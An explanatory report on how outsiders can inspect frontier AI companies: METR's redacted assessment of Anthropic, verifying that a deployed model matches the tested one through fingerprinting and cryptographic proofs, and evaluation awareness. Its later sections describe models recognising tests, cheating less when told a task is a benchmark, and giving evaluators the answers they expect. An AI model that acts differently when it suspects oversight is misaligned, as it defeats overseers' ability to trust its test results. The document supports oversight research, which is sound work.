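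Such a figure depends as much on the old results as on the new ones. If a company's score rose by 10 points a year before the change and by 19 points a year after it, progress appears to be 1.9 times as fast. But if the old records were poor and the score had really been rising by 13.6 points a year, the true figure is only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

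Readers can't fully weigh these possibilities, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

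METR disclosed the gaps at the top of its assessment. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and described other important redactions where they affected the argument. It could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR here resembles an information barrier at a warhead inspection, in that it takes in secrets and gives the public only a conclusion. But the two sides at an inspection can examine the barrier's design and test it on known objects beforehand. The public can read about METR's methods but has no comparable way to test its judgement on the hidden evidence.

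Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors. But Anthropic also profits from keeping such methods secret, and it alone decided what to remove. The October terms may not account for the redactions, because METR started this work in August, and for this assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only material in a few agreed categories.

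METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion paper, shows what METR could still contribute. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Less than two" and "about two" both fairly describe 1.97, but they give readers different impressions. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

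### Why outsiders ask for the company's own tools

Evaluators who rely less on an AI company's tools can end up seeing much less. A nuclear inspector can learn a lot by holding a detector against a drum, but an evaluator who sends questions to an AI model from outside learns only how it answers them, not what the model did inside the company last month, whether staff ignored a warning, or how a newer model is behaving in training.

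AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026, calls on all frontier AI companies to give embedded evaluators the systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior employees use for similar risk assessments. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. This request would be strange under the strong reading of independence, because it asks the inspected companies for their own tools.

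The signatories try to protect independence in other ways. They say AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should control their own text, talk freely to the company's board, and be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their conclusions are unwelcome. Each company should also bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree. The letter cites the AEF-1 standard, a set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of putting such conditions into practice.

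Some of the signatories lead organisations that could win this kind of work, so they have an interest in the proposal. But they describe embedding as an addition to wider public transparency and access for other researchers, not a replacement. The letter's terms might not have prevented the redactions in November, because they allow companies to protect critical interests in intellectual property.

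Documents alone may not help much either. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The November assessment partly supports this. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas, which a benchmark score would not have revealed. But interviews can also mislead. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, far more than METR's estimate of the speedup in the company's overall progress.

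### Objections to embedded evaluators

Chiodo, like the law professor Lilian Edwards, fears cultural capture, since evaluators who have Friday drinks with a company's staff may find it hard to criticise their new friends. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

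METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, its monitoring weaker than the public report implied, and its description of its own speed too modest. Yet METR says that its need for good relations with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, though leaving out such a claim may be good practice anyway.

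Payment is a smaller problem for METR, which is funded by donations, than it was for the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories chose and paid. METR does accept free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for when people use their models, and SE Gyges argues that these are worth a lot of money. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, but it may need them to run its tests, so a company that can cut off the supply has some control over METR's instruments even if it hasn't bought influence over METR itself.

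Other evaluators depend on companies more directly. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, according to 春夏冬. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic says that governments or a fund with several backers should eventually pay for evaluators, but that neither source of funding exists yet. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

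Anthropic's model for the arrangement is bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. SE Gyges objects that bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Six people can't meet that standard, but they can investigate a few important questions thoroughly, as fewer people did in the November assessment.

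The dispute over redaction is harder to resolve. Amodei has promised that Anthropic won't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects companies to choose what to remove for commercial and political reasons. A complete ban on redaction would probably fail because companies would stop sharing their most sensitive information. It might work better to let a second evaluator or a public authority see the unredacted evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion. The IAEA does something similar when it sends parts of one swipe sample to several laboratories.

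Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. Cotra concedes that METR has not fully met this standard. In its report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

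### How much assurance an inspection gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, they verify continuously and should be able to detect attempts by the company to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

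METR's 2026 work would be hard to rate with a single number on this scale. The November assessment lasted eleven weeks and used many internal records, so it went well beyond a short API test. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR largely had to trust the records it received. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The IAEA, by contrast, plans its shared equipment assuming that a state will try to cheat. A company could therefore get a favourable report from a careful, well-informed evaluator and still be far from AAL-4.

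### What the law gives inspectors

The European Union has the clearest legal power to test models itself. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

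This lets European inspectors choose their own questions and use their own grading tools. But the article doesn't explicitly entitle them to a copy of the weights or to run the model on their own computers. If the Commission accepts an API, the company still operates the machine that produces the answers.

American rules give inspectors less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. It does not require them to hire evaluators or admit state inspectors. The Illinois requirement for independent audits doesn't start until 2028.

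Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to 春夏冬, the industry has no common standard yet for what companies should show evaluators or how evaluators should report their findings.

The companies and their evaluators still settle most of the practical terms by contract, including which tools the evaluators may use. In nuclear inspection, paragraph 75 of INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA arrange to use its own measuring equipment. Neither the AI Act nor the Californian law gives an AI inspector an equivalent right to install independent measuring tools on a company's computers.

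## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone can download. It appeared in second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, reported the ranking and then added a correction that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". Willison (2025) later quoted LMArena's complaint that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters.

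LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In them, the ranked version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena ranked the released version below several older models. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

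LMArena could run that second test because Meta had published the weights. If a company keeps its weights secret, an inspector who sends questions through the API can't see which model answers them.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, define the problem as testing whether P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x). The two are equal if, for any prompt x, the API gives each possible answer y with the same probability as the model the company says it is running. A company may break this equality to save money, by sending some requests to a smaller model or by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation).

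A provider may also accidentally serve a model that behaves differently from the one tested. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, and that nobody caught them for weeks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 API endpoints (the addresses to which users send requests) from 10 providers over more than four months. The results suggested that undisclosed changes were pervasive. An inspector's report can therefore go out of date even if nobody intends to deceive.

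### Comparing answers with a reference copy

The crudest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues defeated this test by adding a hidden instruction that told other companies' models to call themselves LLaMA. They also trained classifiers to recognise a model by its style. Earlier researchers had told different models apart this way with about 98 per cent accuracy, but Cai and colleagues' classifiers were about 50 per cent accurate at telling a model from its quantised version, no better than chance.

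A more sensitive test uses a reference copy of the model, which the inspector runs on a separate computer. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) send 200 ordinary prompts to the API and feed each answer to the reference copy. The copy gives the probability that it would have written each fragment of the answer. The inspector adds up how surprising the fragments are, subtracts the total expected from the real model, and divides by the normal spread. An answer with a total surprise of 130, when 100 is expected and the spread is 8, scores 30 ÷ 8, or 3.75. The test counts answers that score above 3.

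Honest providers also differ from one another. Many change the "temperature", a setting that controls how often the computer picks less likely fragments, which makes all answers a little more or less surprising. Mei and colleagues therefore first find the temperature that best fits the whole batch. A substitute model still stands out because some of its answers look odd at any temperature. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers run the reference copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one case, more than five odd answers out of 200 triggered the alarm.

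The test costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a substitute answered a tenth of the requests, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, when the answers were long, it almost never detected one deployment of the claimed model's previous release, even if that release answered a quarter of the requests.

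An inspector can't run this test on a model with secret weights. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid this problem by using a trusted endpoint as the reference. They repeatedly prompt both endpoints to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With 250 requests, costing less than five cents, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, including closed ones. It is designed to catch resellers that swap in a different model, and its reference is the developer's own endpoint, so an inspector who suspects the developer has no trusted reference to use.

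The inspector can still check whether the model has changed since the inspection. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can alter how often each word appears, so the inspector records the pattern on the day of the test and repeats the prompts later. For most of the commercial APIs they tried, Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find suitable prompts.

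All these methods can mistake a harmless change for a substitution. The test by Mei and colleagues flagged one provider in 79 to 99 per cent of audits because the provider added its own instructions to the prompts, as its documentation stated. A dishonest company can also try to recognise the inspector's prompts and send only those to the real model. One advantage of the API-TAIL method is that it uses ordinary questions, which are harder to recognise than 50 identical requests to pick a colour.

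### Recomputing a sample of answers

An inspector with a copy of the weights can also rerun the calculation that produced an answer. The company records the prompt, the answer, the settings and the random seed, a number that determines which of the likely fragments the computer picks. The inspector selects some records, repeats the calculation on a separate machine, and compares the results. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a similar check in *Defending against model weight exfiltration* to catch thieves who smuggle out weights disguised as answers. The check depends on the seed because a prompt has many plausible answers, and knowing the seed lets the inspector predict nearly every fragment of the recorded one.

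Two machines may give different answers to the same prompt even when both run the correct model. Different chips add up long lists of numbers in different orders and round at each step. The resulting tiny differences can change which fragment of text the model picks next, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, therefore compares numbers the model computes internally. The provider condenses them into a fingerprint, and the inspector checks that the reference copy produces nearly the same one. In its developers' experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

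Recomputation provides strong evidence, but the inspector must have the model's weights, and companies with secret models refuse to hand them over. If the inspector's computer is instead kept in the company's building, the two sides face the same problem as in warhead inspections, where each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the work of this check. The company first sends the inspector a short fingerprint that fixes a record of the whole calculation, and the inspector then asks to see randomly chosen parts. In tests on two fairly small models, this cut the time needed to produce the evidence from minutes to milliseconds. But because the inspector checks only a sample, a company that falsified a small part of the calculation might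 escape detection.

### Certificates from secure hardware

Secure hardware lets the company keep its weights, but the inspector has to trust the chip maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell processors that can seal off part of a computer, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens there. When the sealed part starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software and signs a certificate with a secret key built into the chip. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how an auditor compares this fingerprint with that of the published source code. To identify the model as well, the software has to take a fingerprint of the weights and include it in the certificate.

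This slows the model down much less than cryptographic proof does. Companies already sell it, mainly to customers who want to keep their prompts private. One provider that uses only such machines was processing 40 to 75 billion tokens a day for a single reseller until 11 November 2026. Anthropic has published its own early design work, which aims to protect its weights and its users' data.

The reseller cut off that provider in November after a breach. Miller reports that the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At a second provider, the secure hardware worked, but attackers got in through flaws in the software it was protecting. Volunteers had reviewed that software for months and noticed one of the weak points, but not the attackers' full route. A certificate can prove which program is running, but someone still has to review that program for flaws.

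The inspected company also has the machines in its building. Chip makers design these protections mainly against attacks through software, and don't promise that the protections will stop an owner who opens the machine and probes it with laboratory equipment. A small reseller is unlikely to try this, but a large AI company or a state might.

### FlashProve

With a cryptographic proof, the inspector doesn't have to trust the company or the chip maker. The company computes an answer, then produces a file showing that a particular set of weights generated it. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights. Like the zero-knowledge comparison of warheads, the proof establishes one fact about a secret object and reveals nothing else about it.

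Zero-knowledge proofs of inference used to be far too slow for large models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion weights. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to detect resellers that substitute cheaper models and attackers who tamper with answers, and as a possible tool for verifying limits on AI development.

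FlashProve works in three steps:

1. The company makes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights, and publishes it. This takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
2. The company answers a request as usual. Afterwards, a program called the prover goes through the calculation again and produces a proof.
3. The user or inspector runs a second program, the verifier, on the prompt, the answer, the commitment and the proof. It accepts or rejects the claim that the committed model gave this answer.

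The verifier can use a technique called sumcheck to check the calculation without repeating it. Running a language model mostly consists of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and sumcheck is a shortcut for verifying very long sums. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that each FlashProve proof contains about 2,000 sumchecks.

For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy takes the values 0, 2, 3 and 6. The company claims that these values add up to 11, and the verifier wants to check this without adding them.

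- The company sends a shorter formula in which it has already added up the two cases for y. This is 5x + 3. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they make 11.
- The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. The shorter formula gives 23, so the company must now show that f(4, 0) and f(4, 1) add up to 23. It sends the formula 7y + 8, which gives 8 and 15.
- The verifier picks a random y, say 10. The last formula gives 78. The verifier works out f(4, 10) from the original formula and also gets 78.

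If the company had falsely claimed a total of 12, it would have had to start with a different formula, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x almost always exposes the difference. At x = 4, the false formula gives 27 instead of 23. The company then has to support 27 with another false formula, and the final check will almost certainly fail. Real systems choose x from an enormous range of numbers, so a false claim is extremely unlikely to go undetected. Each round halves the number of terms, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion terms.

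In the last step, the company supplies a number the verifier needs, which depends on the weights, and evidence that this number fits the commitment. The two sides don't have to exchange messages, because the company derives the proof's "random" choices from a cryptographic hash of everything it has already written and can't control them. Random masking numbers keep the proof from revealing the weights.

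Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a widely used AI chip, when it works on 24 requests at once. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The prover uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so a company couldn't afford to prove every answer. But proving one answer in a thousand would increase its total GPU time by less than 10 per cent.

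The prototype can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, roughly 750 words of English. A long document, an hour of work by an AI agent, or the standing instructions that some companies add to every prompt would far exceed that limit. In August 2026, a start-up called Attestable announced proofs with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, but noze notes that the company labelled its speed figures as alpha results.

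Proof systems also work with whole numbers, while companies usually run models with rounded decimals. Anthropic tested a version of Maverick with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. A company that serves a more precise version would have to switch to the compressed one or accept a proof about a slightly different model from the one it serves. Maverick is also an old model now. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 160th of 248, with an index score of 132 against the best model's 173.

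### Spot checks

An inspector can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, just as a nuclear inspector can open a sample of containers. If a company uses another model for 1 per cent of its answers, checking 300 randomly chosen answers has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one substitution, because the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

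The table shows how many checks this takes at different substitution rates, and roughly what they would cost with FlashProve if every request were the maximum length.

| Share of answers substituted | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time to produce the proofs on one H100 | Size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes | 0.5 GB |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes | 5.6 GB |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours | 56 GB |

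As with the containers, these odds hold only if the company can't predict the inspector's choice, so the inspector has to choose after the company has fixed its answers. FlashProve allows this because the prover works on finished answers. The company could send the inspector a fingerprint of the day's full log each evening, and the inspector could pick the entries the next morning.

The log also has to be complete, since a company could leave the substituted answers out. The inspector can send some requests from ordinary customer accounts and either check that they appear in the log or demand proofs for the answers. If the company can't produce a valid proof for an answer, the check fails.

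The inspector must also demand proofs during the original safety test. Otherwise the company could commit to one model, use it for every customer, and give the inspector a better-behaved one to test. If the proofs from the test and from ordinary use match the same commitment, the same weights produced both sets of answers.

### A verifier written by the inspected company

Anthropic is one of the companies that such a tool would be used to inspect, which disqualifies FlashProve under the strong reading of independence. But independence matters only for the verifier. The inspector doesn't have to trust the prover, because a sound verifier rejects false proofs no matter who made them. A faulty prover might leak the weights, but the company bears that risk.

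Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, protocol and mathematical proofs under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two verifiers. The fast one, for everyday use, is written in C++, and the slow one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The team used Lean to prove that the slow verifier accepts only claims that the protocol's security theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

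杨 says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, did most of the writing, programming and checking. The Lean proofs make up about 95 per cent of the published files. An inspector can still check these proofs without trusting Anthropic or Claude, by running any of the several independently written checkers that Lean (2026) lists.

These programs confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem the inspector needs. Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly, and that people have to read the Lean statements to find out. Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's developers, had earlier used Claude to check the theorems behind another proof system. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, he called the result strong evidence but no substitute for thorough peer review.

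An inspector could remove most of the remaining doubt by having outside cryptographers review the theorem and write a new verifier from the published protocol. That would be much easier than authenticating a radiation detector, because every copy of a program is identical and the inspector can run it on any computer outside the company's control. The weak reading of independence therefore seems reasonable here, but it would be too early to rely on a prototype that outsiders have had only a month to examine.

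A valid proof doesn't show whether a model is safe. FlashProve would certify an answer explaining how to build a weapon just as it would certify a refusal. It doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally, and it can't show how the company trained the weights, which requires other evidence. Even when the tested model is identical to the one in use, it may behave well for the inspector and badly for a customer if it can tell them apart.

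## Testing a model that may recognise the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when the car was on the rollers of a testing laboratory. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. Inspectors could have confirmed that the car in the laboratory was identical to the one in the showroom and still have missed the problem.

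### Volkswagen on the road

The evidence came from a small project with a different aim. In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, asked for tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could keep their emissions of nitrogen oxides low. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. A team at West Virginia University got about $69,000 for the study, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

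For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues chose three cars and checked their onboard computers for fault codes. They fitted each car with a portable exhaust analyser and drove it on set routes in California that covered highways, city streets and mountain roads. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. For one of these, the team compared the portable analyser with the laboratory's own equipment to see how much of any gap between road and laboratory results might come from the instruments.

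WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The third was a BMW X5, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
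| Volkswagen with a trap that stores nitrogen oxides | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen that treats its exhaust with urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5, also with urea treatment | At or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads (about 10 times) | Not tested |

The test was misleading because the car's software could recognise the test conditions. The laboratory's instruments were sound. The exhaust was clean while the car was on the rollers, so a better analyser would only have measured the same figure more precisely.

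Road conditions also affected the results. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the second Volkswagen averaged six times the emissions limit. But it stayed below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so a team that tested it only there could have passed it.

The road results showed a gap but not its cause. Thompson and colleagues delivered their report in May 2014 and limited their conclusions to the three cars. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months later, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the Californian regulator that they had used a "defeat device". By then, a European Commission working group was preparing to add road tests to the approval of new cars, according to ICCT (2014), a follow-up study of 15 diesels.

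### An object that responds to inspection

Uranium and adulterated heparin don't change when an inspector tests them. Volkswagen's cars did behave differently when tested, but only because engineers had written software to make them do so, and investigators could look for that software.

An AI model can respond to signs of inspection even if nobody programmed it to. Its training text includes many descriptions of AI tests, and training reinforces any use of clues in a prompt that improves its score. The company may not know that its model has learned to do this, and there is no separate piece of code to find and remove.

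When a model detects that it is being tested, most researchers call this evaluation awareness. It doesn't necessarily spoil the test, since the model may still act as it would have otherwise. Researchers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes as a result.

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model transcripts of conversations and ask which were tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study that did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The best models were nearly as good as people at telling tests from real use, though they overestimated how many transcripts were tests. However, a model that can identify tests when asked may not consider whether it is being tested during ordinary work.

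Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its 2026 audits from transcripts in which the model didn't mention a test, but acknowledged that this was far from conclusive. A more direct method is to change one clue, keep the rest of the task the same, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

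### Transluce's study of user identity

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) used this last method. The researchers, working with the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. They ran the models in Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's account email address into the text the model receives, and added a short memory file with the user's name and employer or job.

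The study had 280 identities, in four groups of 70. One group consisted of well-known people in AI, and another of invented people with the same employers. The other two were celebrities from outside AI and ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline. Each identity came with about 100 items from each of four tasks:

- The model chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way.
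- It estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question.
- It graded an AI's answer from 1 to 10.
- It responded to requests that might or might not be harmful.

The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, the model's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower. Its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. In the dilemmas, it reasoned before stating its confidence 4 percentage points more often. It was also more cautious with invented employees of the same organisations, but less so, which means an employer's name alone can have some effect.

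Some individuals produced much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, almost eight times the spread among ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, but 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. An inspector therefore couldn't correct for the effect by adding a fixed amount to every result. Zhong and colleagues stress that the findings don't reflect on the people named, and they found no sign that any of those people had sought special treatment.

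They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount. Newer models' written reasoning was less informative. GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64 per cent of its reasoning texts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent, although their behaviour still changed with the user's identity. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the recent models, at 63 per cent.

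Recognising a user isn't the same as recognising a test, and most of the tasks asked the model for judgements rather than important work. But inspectors also have names and employers that a model may recognise. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the study on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the second-largest shift came from an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. With Claude, the same invented person ranked only 37th. An evaluator who logs in from a work account may therefore get somewhat different answers than customers do, and how different will depend on the model.

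### Other measurements from 2026

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested two Claude models on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced it from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as the one for Fable 5.2 could turn a failing model into a passing one.

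Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results if that purpose was stated correctly and worsened them if it was not. A model might, for example, mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning.

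This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line said that the task was a test and also that it measured behaviour. It also means that an inspector can't treat a test score as a best case.

In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 per cent. Anthropic got these numbers partly by reading the models' internal activity, so they don't depend only on what the models write. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audits overstate or understate the risk.

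OpenAI's newer models can also often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, treats fixed tests as only one part of the evidence, alongside monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found test recognition in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

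### Making the test look like real use

An inspector can try to remove clues that can reveal a test, such as inconsistent data or tools. In a test that gives an agent a company's email system, the dates, names and error messages all have to fit together. Ivanov, who designed a set of tests called LURE for this purpose, reports having made them indistinguishable from data on real use. Ivanov argues that it does little harm if a model also suspects a test during ordinary work, as long as it can't tell tests from real use, because the test results will still apply to real use.

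Making a test realistic takes a lot of skilled work, which may need redoing because a newer model may notice something its predecessor missed. To check whether a test is realistic, the inspector also needs genuine records for comparison, and the company usually holds them. The Transluce study adds a further difficulty: many tests use made-up people and companies, which may miss behaviour that depends on real ones, but a test that puts real people into invented scandals could harm them if it leaked.

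Testers can avoid inventing most of a scenario by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, takes conversations that users had with a recent model, removes identifying details, and has the unreleased model continue each one from an early point by writing the next reply. Graders can then estimate how often the new model would misbehave if people used it in the same way. Because the users really wanted help, the conversations contain fewer signs of a test.

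However, the conversation still contains the old model's replies, which the new model would not have written. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that several leading models can tell when someone has inserted or edited their earlier replies. Replay also can't show what people will ask of a new model once they discover it can do more than the old one.

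The main obstacle for an outside inspector is that the conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get them, and it has looked at public chat data as a substitute. Inspectors can use this data without relying on company records, but the people who agree to share their chats may not be typical, and a model may have seen published conversations in training.

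### Anonymous accounts and samples from actual use

Inspectors can also open ordinary customer accounts under neutral names, much as officials buy tablets in a pharmacy without saying why. This hides the inspector from both the company and the model, and costs little more than the subscriptions. It is most informative when the inspector also sends the same questions through an official account, as the West Virginia team tested the same cars on the road and on rollers.

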